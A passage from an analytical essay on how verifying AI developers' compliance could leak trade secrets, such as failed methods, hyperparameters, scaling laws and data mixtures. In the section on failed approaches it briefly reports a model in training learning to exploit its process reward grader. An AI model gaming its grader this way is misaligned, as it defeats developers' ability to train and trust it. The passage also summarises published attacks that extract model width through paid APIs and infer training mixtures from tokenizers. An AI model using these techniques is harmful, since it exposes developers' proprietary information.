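For verification, the timing of an inspection matters as much as the secrets it could expose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once o1 was on sale, it was public knowledge that the concept worked, so an inspection could no longer leak that fact. But an inspection could leak such an insight if it took place a year before a launch, or if the developer never meant to sell the system.

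### Failures stay secret longer

A product gives competitors evidence of what worked but hardly any evidence of what its developer tried and abandoned, so negative results can remain secret long after a launch.

Guo and colleagues published two of their failed approaches. One was a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model they were training also learned to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader took more computing power. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It had worked for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting the search left the model stuck with mediocre solutions, and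 training a second model to judge unfinished answers proved difficult.

Both approaches were natural to try. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had published work on supervising the reasoning process, and CSET's observers suspected that o1 relied on something similar. A rival about to spend heavily on either approach could have saved money by learning that DeepSeek had given up on it, and one bit of leaked information would have been enough to reveal that.

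If a rival plans to test 20 independent approaches at $5 million each, and all 20 have already failed elsewhere, a list of yes/no answers on whether each one works, which contains at most 20 bits, would save it $100 million. Each answer saves $5 million, so the damage is proportional to the number of answers leaked, and even a single leaked answer does damage.

A negative result can also mislead whoever obtains it. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't mean the approaches can't work. In one comparison, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did much worse than their own until they changed one setting from its default, and then it nearly caught up. A rival who had heard only that the algorithm "failed" would have drawn the wrong conclusion. So the harm from a leaked failure depends on how general the failure is, which a one-word answer doesn't reveal.

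### Ideas cannot be returned

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of it, in which only the seller knows the invention's value, *ω*, and the buyer can use without paying whatever part the seller discloses. The seller therefore discloses nothing and settles for what the invention is worth without an investor.

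A developer that has to prove compliance is in a worse position than the inventor, who can walk away from the sale. If the developer refuses every inspection under a verification agreement, it looks like it is cheating. It also cannot undo a disclosure, because inspectors remember what they have seen.

Stephenson and colleagues propose a solution that resembles Cankaya's evaluation environment. Programs acting for the buyer and seller examine the invention inside secure hardware and bargain over a price. The hardware releases the invention only if they agree, and deletes it otherwise. Because real hardware has flaws, several providers can each hold a piece of the secret, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has an independent chance *p* of detection and the penalty for a provider is *C*, the scheme deters theft as long as the secret is worth no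 more than

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

Under the formula, a secret worth up to $2.1 billion can be protected with three providers, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $100 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the limit drops to about $112 million. The formula requires someone who can impose the penalty, which is hard to arrange when the thief is a state. The chance of detection may be very low for a research direction, since a rival that starts working on reinforcement learning can always claim to have thought of it independently.

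### More than a tenfold cluster?

By 2024, leading laboratories had largely stopped publishing their advances, and some observers began to argue that their unpublished secrets would soon matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If so, an agreement that controlled chips but exposed methods would fail to protect the more important of the two.

Part of the argument rests on steady gains in efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a year's progress was equivalent to roughly tripling computing power. At that rate, a tenfold advantage corresponds to about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage to about four. To gain that much, a rival would have to be years behind and obtain nearly everything it had missed.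 The estimate is therefore useful for judging the value of a laboratory's combined secrets, but not very useful for judging the effect of a leak of a few bits.

The argument is stronger for breakthroughs that extra computing power can't replace. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-4o answer each 2024 AIME problem 64 times and take the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 solved 79.8% with a single attempt. Sixty-four times the effort with the old method was no substitute for the new one. (This comparison concerns computing power for answering questions, not for training.)

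Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Results from R1 provide some evidence for this. When Guo and colleagues applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 47% on the 2024 AIME, while the much larger R1-Zero reached 77.9%. The same small model reached 72.6% when it was trained on R1's outputs instead, so a rival with limited resources might prefer access to a good model to the idea behind it.

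In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found a similar dependence on scale. Earlier research had estimated that training efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale experiments and surveyed other innovations, but together these accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefits increase as models grow, above all the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer. The same one-sentence leak of such an insight may therefore be worth little to a university group but a great deal to a state with a giant computing cluster.

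Putting an idea into practice also takes skill. People have often said that the main secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked, and Hiroshima revealed that. The Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the project, followed in August 1945. It described the main routes to bomb material in general terms but withheld much of the engineering. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, although its spies had also obtained detailed design information. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, the judgment and skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

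AI research also involves tacit knowledge, but this protects its secrets less than it does in bomb-making. A laboratory can test an idea within days or weeks, without first building a plutonium plant. Working code can be published or stolen, and a laboratory can hire people who have the skill. A verdict of a few bits can't convey tacit knowledge, but an evaluator who spends months among a developer's researchers may pick some up.

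The leak of a bare idea also matters because ideas can be expensive to find. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million but excluded its earlier research and experiments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware had other uses, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of finding the recipe. But a rival who knows what to build can skip at least some of the experiments excluded from the $5.6 million.

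Independent discovery limits all these values. If a rival would have found the same method in four months, the leak saves it four months and what it would have spent on the rest of the search. The claim about tenfold clusters therefore fits best when one side is far ahead and its rivals are not close to the same discoveries. The objections about computing power and skill are weakest for the rivals that matter most in Cankaya's scenario, which are states. These states have large data centers and experienced laboratories, so they may lack little more than a sentence of information.

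### When the verdict reveals the method

Some rules that states might want to verify concern research methods directly, such as the ban on neuralese (reasoning with no readable form). Suppose rivals think there is a 10% chance that a leading developer's best model uses neuralese. A reliable verdict of "not compliant" would give them about 3.3 bits of information. They would learn that a developer with great expertise thought the banned approach valuable enough to risk being caught. Rivals who had dismissed the approach would then have a reason to invest in it, so the agreement would help spread the technique it was meant to stop.

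"Compliant" carries only about 0.15 bits here, but it can still be harmful. If the developer's model is the best in the world, its competitors learn that readable reasoning is enough to reach that level. A competitor about to spend $50 million on neuralese to catch up might save the money.

How surprising a verdict is depends on the developer's incentives, and there is some evidence that keeping reasoning readable reduces performance. When Guo and colleagues rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, its performance dropped slightly. A ban on neuralese is a much stricter demand, so this result is weak evidence of how much performance a developer would give up by complying.

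A duty to declare methods can reveal the secrets of a developer that has done nothing wrong. If an agreement in August 2024 had required companies to report any large-scale use of reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought, a "yes" from OpenAI would have revealed the main point of its September announcement. The damage would have been small, because the announcement was only a few weeks away. The same answer about a method that a developer planned to use internally for two years could have eliminated most of its lead.

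Negotiating the questions can also leak information. In Cankaya's design, the prover can refuse a screening program, but each decision to accept or refuse may reveal up to one bit. If a developer accepts every proposed test for neuralese except one that covers compressed notes passed between reasoning steps, its rivals will suspect that it uses such notes. Negotiators can reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording of the tests before developers know which version would affect them.

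They can also combine several rules into one verdict. If a developer fails a list of a dozen rules, rivals learn less about its methods because they can't tell which rule it broke. The verifier can't tell either, so it has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the violation was a banned architecture or a missing report.

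## Architecture and hyperparameters

After choosing a research method, a developer still has to set dozens of numbers, such as the number and width of the network's layers and how fast the model learns. Anthropic guards its architecture closely, while other companies publish detailed configurations of models that anyone can download.

### A configuration in 28 bits

Suppose a rival knows only that a developer's learning rate lies between 0.00001 and 0.001, a 100-fold range, or about 6.6 doublings. Values spaced half a doubling apart give about 13 candidates, so identifying the right one takes log2(13), or about 3.7 bits.

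The same calculation works for other settings. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and its depth is the number of layers. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which means their layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

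| Setting | Assumed range | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.001, in half-doublings | 13 | 3.7 |
| Batch size | 1 million to 64 million tokens, in half-doublings | 13 | 3.7 |
| Width | 1,024 to 16,384, in multiples of 128 | 121 | 6.9 |
| Depth | 16 to 128 layers | 113 | 6.8 |
| Experts per layer | 32 to 512, in multiples of 32 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Experts used per token | 4 to 10 | 7 | 2.8 |

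The ranges for experts come from nine model families in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026). Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that deployed models almost always use multiples of powers of two for the width, so the table counts only widths that are multiples of 128. The other ranges are rough assumptions.

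The six settings take about 28 bits, so a monthly yes/no verdict could leak them in 28 months. A complete configuration has more entries, such as the number of attention heads and the learning rate schedule. Thirty more settings with 16 options each would add 120 bits, bringing the total to about 150 bits, which would still fit in 20 bytes.

These counts are too high for a well-informed rival, because they treat all candidates as equally likely and all settings as independent. Someone who knows a model's size and width, for example, can make a good guess at its depth. The rival also doesn't need the developer's own configuration, only a good one, and there may be many. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that many combinations come close to the best result when a developer tunes learning rate, batch size and momentum together. (Momentum is how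 much of its previous direction each training step keeps.)

### A near miss is almost as good

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, measured what a wrong learning rate costs. They trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at each. They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the batch size is right and the learning rate is *x* times the best value, their formula for the extra loss simplifies to

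*h* × (*x* − 1)² / *x*

where *h* depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. It is about 0.01 for a model with 500 million parameters (another name for weights) and 30 billion training tokens. Using twice or half the best rate then adds 0.005 to a loss that is usually between 2 and 3. A rate ten times too high or too low adds 0.08.

Suppose a rival can afford only one training run of this kind and picks the middle of the range from 0.00001 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. If every part of that scale is equally likely to contain the best rate and each leaked bit halves the range, the formula gives these averages:

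| Bits leaked | Average extra loss | Removed by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | – |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The first bit removes about 80% of the avoidable loss. It may be worth even more, because a learning rate that is far too high can make training fail. In the earlier example of a rival with a single attempt, the last bit was the most valuable because only one of the 16 settings worked. Here a setting close to the best one works almost as well, so the first bits leaked do most of the damage even if the rival can't test guesses.

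### A million GPU hours behind five numbers

A large amount of computation can stand behind a very short formula. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models to find out how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. The project used nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost they put at over $1 million, and processed about 100 trillion tokens. Their result, which they call the Step Law, is

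learning rate = 1.79 × *N*^−0.713 × *D*^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × *D*^0.571

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the batch size is in tokens. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million.

The experiments covered models from 60 million to one billion parameters and datasets from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. Li and colleagues left the largest combination out of the fit to test the law. The loss at the predicted settings was 0.09% above the lowest they found by exhaustive search, compared with about 0.4% to 0.95% for earlier formulas. The law also held for mixture-of-experts models with about two billion parameters and for data with much more program code. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so applying the law to them is an extrapolation.

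The Step Law has five constants. At three significant digits each, they contain about 50 bits, so each bit took more than $20,000 worth of computation to find. If the law had been secret, a leak of those 50 bits could have saved the whole cost for a rival who wanted the same law. That cost was still modest compared with the $5.6 million of computing in DeepSeek-V3's final training run, and the law has no value as a secret now that it has been published.

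### Rediscovery on small models

A rival who needs settings for only one model can spend much less than it would take to find a general law, because most of the tuning can be done on small models. One way to do this is maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adjusts a network's initial weights and step sizes to its width, so that the learning rate that works best on a narrow model also works on a wide one. Li and colleagues note that muP requires changes to the network and gives no guidance on batch size, different data or longer training. Other researchers have worked on some of these gaps, and *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models.

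A developer can also fit a formula to small runs and extrapolate. In the most thorough search that Wang and colleagues recommend, the developer tries four to six model sizes at each of the five budgets and, for each size, a set of learning rate and batch size combinations, for example 16. That takes at most 96 runs per budget and about 1.4 × 10^22 operations in total.

For comparison, the AI company Poolside trained its model Laguna XS.2 on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The model uses 3 billion of its 33.4 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter and token, the training took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, so the whole search would take less than 3% as much compute. If the extrapolation works, a leak of both settings would save a rival of Poolside's size at most that much compute, plus the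 time the search takes.

When Wang and colleagues moved on to longer runs with one-billion-parameter models, the best settings differed from the extrapolated ones, and they had to search again. But the time saved may be short. Poolside released XS.2 only five weeks after starting to train it, and the company already uses AI agents to design and run experiments.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

A leak of a few bits can be very valuable when the whole field has a setting wrong. Around 2021, developers mostly spent additional computing power on larger models and trained many of them on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that DeepMind's Gopher should have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much data. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher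 and other larger models.

The rule that came out of this work is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. It follows from an approximate formula for the loss,

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

where *E* is the part of the loss that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. The loss is lowest where *αA* / *N*^*α* = *βB* / *D*^*β*. Experiments put *α* and *β* close together, and if they are equal, the best ratio *D* / *N* is (*B* / *A*)^(1/*α*), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives *α* = 0.35 and *B* = 2.85 × *A* as values that produce the ratio of 20.

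A rival who considered the ratios 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 equally likely would need fewer than three bits to learn which was closest. If DeepMind had kept the rule secret, a competitor about to start a huge training run could have learned from those bits that the run would waste much of its budget. Finding the rule independently would have required many experiments; DeepMind used more than 400 models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

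Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. The rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the finished model, and a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Laguna XS.2 used about 900, or 10,000 counting only active parameters. A leak of the ratio today would mainly reveal how heavily a developer expects customers to use the model.

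### What outsiders have measured

In 2024, outsiders could cheaply measure the width of several commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) recovered the widths of five OpenAI models through the company's paid API. Measuring the three oldest, ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536), cost one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

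Carlini and colleagues published the first three widths because OpenAI had retired those models, but withheld the other two at the company's request. They also warned other providers before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They published the figure and argued that such measurements benefit the public because customers can use them to detect unannounced changes to a model.

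A model's width takes about seven bits to state. Anyone with customer access could have learned it for less than $1,000, so a leak was worth no more than that to a rival with such access. OpenAI's request suggests that it considered the number sensitive anyway. Width often goes with total size, so it gives a clue to what a model costs to run. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of their attack, which also recovered one layer of weights from some of the models.

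The changes to the interfaces raised the replacement cost considerably, and a rival today would get a much less accurate answer than in 2024. Ellis and colleagues developed a method that works under the new restrictions and tested it on 32 open models, where they could check the answers. Its estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for only four models. For models with more than three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens of queries for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

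A model's total size is harder to hide. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) found lower bounds on the parameter counts of closed models from their text output alone. The bounds grew sharply between generations at some developers, while others seemed to keep their models below a fixed size.

### Numbers out of context

Much of the case against alarm rests on the fact that a setting belongs to a particular model, dataset and training procedure. Even published formulas disagree about whether the best learning rate goes up or down when the amount of data doubles:

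| Formula | Optimizer | Best learning rate when data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AdamW | Rises by 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, for a Qwen3.5-style model | Mainly Muon | Falls by 10% |
| Poolside, with a fixed batch size | Muon | Falls by 17% |

Part of the disagreement over how the learning rate should change as training data grows comes from batch size. Poolside multiplies its learning rate by the square root of any increase in batch size, so if the batch grew with the data as in the Step Law, its rate would barely change. A rival who obtained one of these formulas without knowing how its owner had set the batch size could raise the learning rate when it should be lowered, or lower it when it should be raised.

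The best learning rate also depends on the length of the training run and the size of the model. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), tuning on half a billion tokens slightly favored one learning rate, but half that rate gave a lower loss every time in the longer runs. By Poolside's formula, with the same data and batch size, the learning rate for its XS.2 model would be about 2.6 times too high for M.1, which has nearly eight times as many active parameters.

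By contrast, the shape of the network seems to have little effect on the best learning rate. When Li and colleagues compared models with 430 million parameters but very different depths and widths, the best learning rate stayed between about 0.001 and 0.002. A rival could therefore use a leaked learning rate without knowing the model's shape, provided it knew the model's size, the optimizer, the batch size and roughly how much data there was.

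The best value for a setting can depend heavily on the rest of the system. Engineers at the Russian company Yandex used small runs to predict the best learning rate for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). They got 0.00051 when they measured loss on held-out training text, but about 0.00082 when they used other data that agreed better with benchmark scores. When an earlier full-size run became unstable, they had first suspected that the learning rate was too high, but the model trained stably at the predicted rate once they added a term to its training objective. A rival who copied the learning rate without that term could have ended up with a failed run.

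Yandex also tested how much the exact values matter. In training on two trillion tokens, halving the batch size and adjusting the learning rate to match raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%. Ten benchmarks improved, one got worse, and 48 showed no significant change. This fits the pattern that the last bits of a setting's value matter least.

### What developers already publish

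Companies that release their weights have to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. Many also publish training settings. Poolside states that each token in XS.2 uses 8 of 256 experts plus one that processes every token. Three out of four layers attend to only the previous 512 tokens, while the fourth attends to the whole text. The batch size is 24 million tokens, and the learning rate peaks at 0.0005 and declines over the last 30% of training.

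Other developers use published design details. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a 102-billion-parameter model whose developers kept close to the "proven designs" of two earlier open models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. It uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. Yandex used Kimi Delta Attention, a component from the Chinese Kimi models. A rival who can copy these public designs gains almost nothing from learning that a closed model also uses 8 experts per token.

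Published designs don't settle every choice. *Solar Open Technical Report* compares its model with four well-known open ones, and the only component all five share is the activation function, a simple formula inside each layer. But many of the differences may not matter. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 mixture-of-experts models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. The number and size of the experts had a large effect on quality, while most other choices, such as adding a shared expert, had little. Most of the 150 bits in a full configuration may therefore be of very little use to a rival, even if they are secret.

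Failed architectural ideas and the rules behind hyperparameter settings are still hard to find in public. Companies rarely report which ideas they abandoned and why, according to Wang and colleagues, who built ArchSpace partly to collect such records. Among the public reports that Yandex reviewed, only Poolside's gave an explicit formula for the learning rate. A formula can help a rival with every model it trains, while a single learning rate fits only one, so leaking the 50 bits of a good formula could do more damage than leaking the four bits of a setting.

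### Ordinary and surprising settings

The public consensus on hyperparameters can be wrong for years. The settings OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 became a standard recipe for small research models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one number in that recipe, the learning rate, made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. If a frontier developer found an error of that size in current practice, the correction would fit in a few bits and could save a rival half the cost of a training run. Large developers tune their settings much more carefully, though, so a twofold gain from one number is unlikely at that scale.

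Wen and colleagues also found that some supposed breakthroughs were mostly the result of poor tuning. Developers had claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup was at most 1.4 times and fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Because this advantage shrank with scale, while the transformer's grew, a leaked optimizer choice may be worth less to a rival with a large cluster than to a university group.

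Even a valuable design choice may be easy to rediscover. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that making a 285-billion-parameter model wider and shallower sped up training by about 10% on Huawei's Ascend chips. That would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run, and a one-bit leak could reveal the choice of "wider, not deeper". But a rival can compare the speed of both designs in a short test, so the leak would save it much less than $9 million unless it would never have thought to run the test. The same choice may also be wrong for other chips.

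The damage from answering a verifier's question therefore depends mainly on whether the setting is ordinary or surprising. Suppose a screening program flags learning rates that differ from public formulas by more than a factor of two, and rivals are 95% sure that a leading developer's rate is within that range. If the program reports nothing unusual, the rivals learn about 0.07 bits and carry on as before. If it flags the rate, they learn 4.3 bits. They now know that an experienced developer has found a reason to depart from common practice, and a search on small models may be enough to find the rate itself.

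If a developer withheld only its unusual settings, the gaps would show rivals where to look. To protect those settings, it has to withhold the ordinary ones too, even though most of what it withholds would be harmless to reveal. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its whole architecture from evaluators even if most of it resembles published designs.

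## Training data and its proportions

Once a developer has chosen a method and a configuration, it still needs text to train on. "Training data" covers at least four secrets of very different sizes:

| Secret | Example | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions | "30% program code, 8% mathematics" | 24 bits |
| Sources and filters | Seven dataset names, plus rules for discarding bad pages | Tens of bits for the names, thousands for the rules |
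| Small sets of especially valuable examples | 1,000 problems with worked reasoning | 160 million bits |
| The data itself | 30 trillion tokens of text | 10^15 bits |

The last two sizes assume that a worked example runs to 20,000 characters and that a token averages four.

### Ten million mixtures

Suppose a developer divides its training text among ten sources in steps of 5%. There are 10,015,005 ways to distribute the 20 equal portions among the sources. Since 2^24 is about 16.8 million, 24 bits can identify any of these mixtures.

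A formula can shorten the description of a mixture even further. Developers of multilingual models often take each language's share *p* of the available text and give it a share of the training text proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). With *T* = 1 the shares stay the same, and a higher *T* moves them closer to equal. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight models with published values of *T*. Seven used 1.43, 2 or 3.33, and the eighth used all three in turn. A rival who can estimate how much text each language has could therefore reconstruct such a mixture from about two bits of leaked information.

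A good mixture can save a lot of training. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) used small models to choose new proportions for the Pile, a public collection of text. With no other change, a model 30 times larger then trained 2.6 times as fast.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open models. The researchers train many tiny models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best prediction. They tested the method on models with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens from 64 categories of text. It improved the models' predictions of correct answers on 52 tests by about 12% compared with using each category in proportion to its size. The best mixture matched the final performance of the size-proportional mixture in about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000.

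*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) simplifies the choice further. In its basic method, the best mixture uses almost every category either up to a cap or not at all, so it can be described with little more than one yes/no answer per category. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the method filled four of 24 topics to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Naming those four takes less than 14 bits.

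### When a rough idea is enough

The damage from leaking a few of these bits depends on how quickly performance falls as the mixture moves away from the best one. If performance changes smoothly, the first bits leaked cause most of the damage, as with learning rates, because the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the best mixture. A rival who moves halfway there therefore removes 75% of the avoidable loss.

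Experiments on general ability mostly support this. Two of the methods that Chen, Murray and colleagues compared allotted 6.7% of the text differently but produced almost the same gains, 12.0% and 12.2%. In *FastMix* (2026), three search methods led to average scores of 48.2, 47.5 and 47.2 on 14 benchmarks. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, however, concludes that the proportions most methods find are only slightly better than equal shares, or even worse.

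Shukor, Bethune and colleagues tested this with larger models in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025). They trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from seven sources, changing only the mixture. The scores below are percentages. CORE is a collection of language tasks, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

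| Mixture | CORE | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for a small, high-quality dataset | 58 | 37 | 72 | 79 |
| Optimized for all seven sources | 56 | 32 | 72 | 79 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 70 | 78 |
| Proportional to the size of each source | 52 | 25 | 71 | 79 |

Anyone can choose equal shares without leaked information, and doing so scored within five points of the best mixture on CORE. Common-sense scores hardly varied, while MMLU scores ranged from 25%, the level expected from random guessing, to 37%.

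Specialized skills seem to be more sensitive to the data mixture. Baniecki and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion parameters on web text, mathematics and code. In relative terms, models trained on their mixtures scored 46% higher on a programming test and 14% higher on a grade-school mathematics test than models trained on mixtures from earlier optimization methods. A rival that wants a better programming model may therefore gain considerably from a leaked mixture, even if it already has a good general one.

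### Small searches and large runs

A rival who can find a good mixture with little compute doesn't need the leak. The more thorough of the two low-compute searches in *Olmix* took 272 runs with 30-million-parameter models, or about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. That is less than 0.03% of the compute that Poolside needed to train XS.2. Shukor and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10^22 operations for their small runs, or 5% of the XS.2 figure, but found that 10 to 20 mixtures would have been enough. *FastMix* reports that its search took only 1.3 GPU-hours.

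These savings depend on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones, and the evidence conflicts. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that mixtures of two sources ranked in nearly the same order for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In *Chameleon* (2025), proportions found with an 82-million-parameter model also worked for one with 1.2 billion. But *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that the importance of each source shifts with the amount of data, so small experiments can be misleading.

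Mixture experiments likely fail to scale in part because of repetition, the explanation given in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). A small experiment never runs out of good mathematics text, but a full-size run may have to use the same pages many times.

None of these experiments used a model close to frontier size. If results from small runs are misleading at that scale, a rival would need very large runs to find out which mixture works. A mixture that a leading developer has already tested at full size would then be worth much more than the price of a small search.

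On very long runs, however, the supply of text leaves less to choose. Chen, Murray and colleagues limit each category's share to

*k* × *N* / *R*

where *N* is the number of tokens available in the category, *R* is the number of tokens in the whole run, and *k* is how often the developer is willing to repeat the data. They cite earlier work that found almost no harm from up to four passes. With 100 billion tokens of good mathematics and a run of 30 trillion tokens, four passes would allow a share of at most 1.3%.

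A surprising proportion can therefore reveal how much data a developer has, as well as what it prefers to train on. If a leak showed that mathematics made up 5% of such a run, rivals who assumed the same limit of four passes could infer that the developer had at least 375 billion tokens of mathematical text. They would know to look for a source they had missed, or to suspect that the developer was using a model to write some of the text.

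### What tokenizers reveal

Some proportions are no longer secret because developers have published their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which contain a clue to them. Most developers build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a sample of text, producing an ordered list of merges. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase and colleagues (2024) used these lists to work out what the sample contained.

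Suppose the sample consists of English and program code. The pair "t" and "h" makes up 3% of all pairs in English and 1% in code, while two consecutive spaces make up 0.5% in English and 6% in code. If *c* is the share of code and the tokenizer merged the two spaces before "th", then

0.5 × (1 − *c*) + 6*c* ≥ 3 × (1 − *c*) + *c*

so code makes up at least a third of the sample. Thousands of later merges each add further constraints, and a standard optimization method finds the proportions that fit them best.

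In tests on tokenizers with known training data, the method recovered the proportions with high precision. Hayase and colleagues then applied it to commercial tokenizers and inferred that about 60% of the text used to train the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code, and that 39% of the text GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on was in languages other than English.

These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the model's. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI had built from only one of the collections that went into GPT-3. But the paper also lists publicly available tokenizers from Meta, Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek whose training text came from the models' own training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls the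 inferred proportions "inherently coarse-grained" because they cover only broad categories such as languages or domains.

If performance changes little near the best mix of training data, a rival may need only approximate proportions. If a developer's tokenizer is public, a verdict that revealed the approximate share of code would add little to what rivals can already work out.

### A list that points to terabytes

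A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at four characters per token, takes up about 120 terabytes. A hidden channel of 1,000 bits per second would take about 30,000 years to transmit it. Leaking a few pages of ordinary web text does no harm, since a rival can collect the same kind of text. Licensed archives and customer conversations are harder to replace, but a leak of a few thousand bits would contain only a few sentences from them.

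The list of data sources is a secret that takes little information to leak. The 64 categories in *Olmix* came from only seven sources: a web collection, program code, papers from arXiv, mathematical web pages, scientific PDFs, Wikipedia and another collection of papers. Identifying seven datasets in a catalog of 1,000 takes 58 bits. All seven sources are public, so a rival who learned the list could download the data. The name of a private source would not give a rival the data, but it may help the rival work out which publisher to approach for a license.

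The decisions behind the list can also be stated in a sentence each, though a developer may need many experiments to make them. To imitate the development of a real model, Chen, Murray and colleagues added sources step by step, dropped a collection of mathematical code, reformatted the tables and references in the PDFs, and then split the PDFs by topic. A rival that learns which sources a developer tested and rejected can skip them, just as it can skip a research approach that has already failed.

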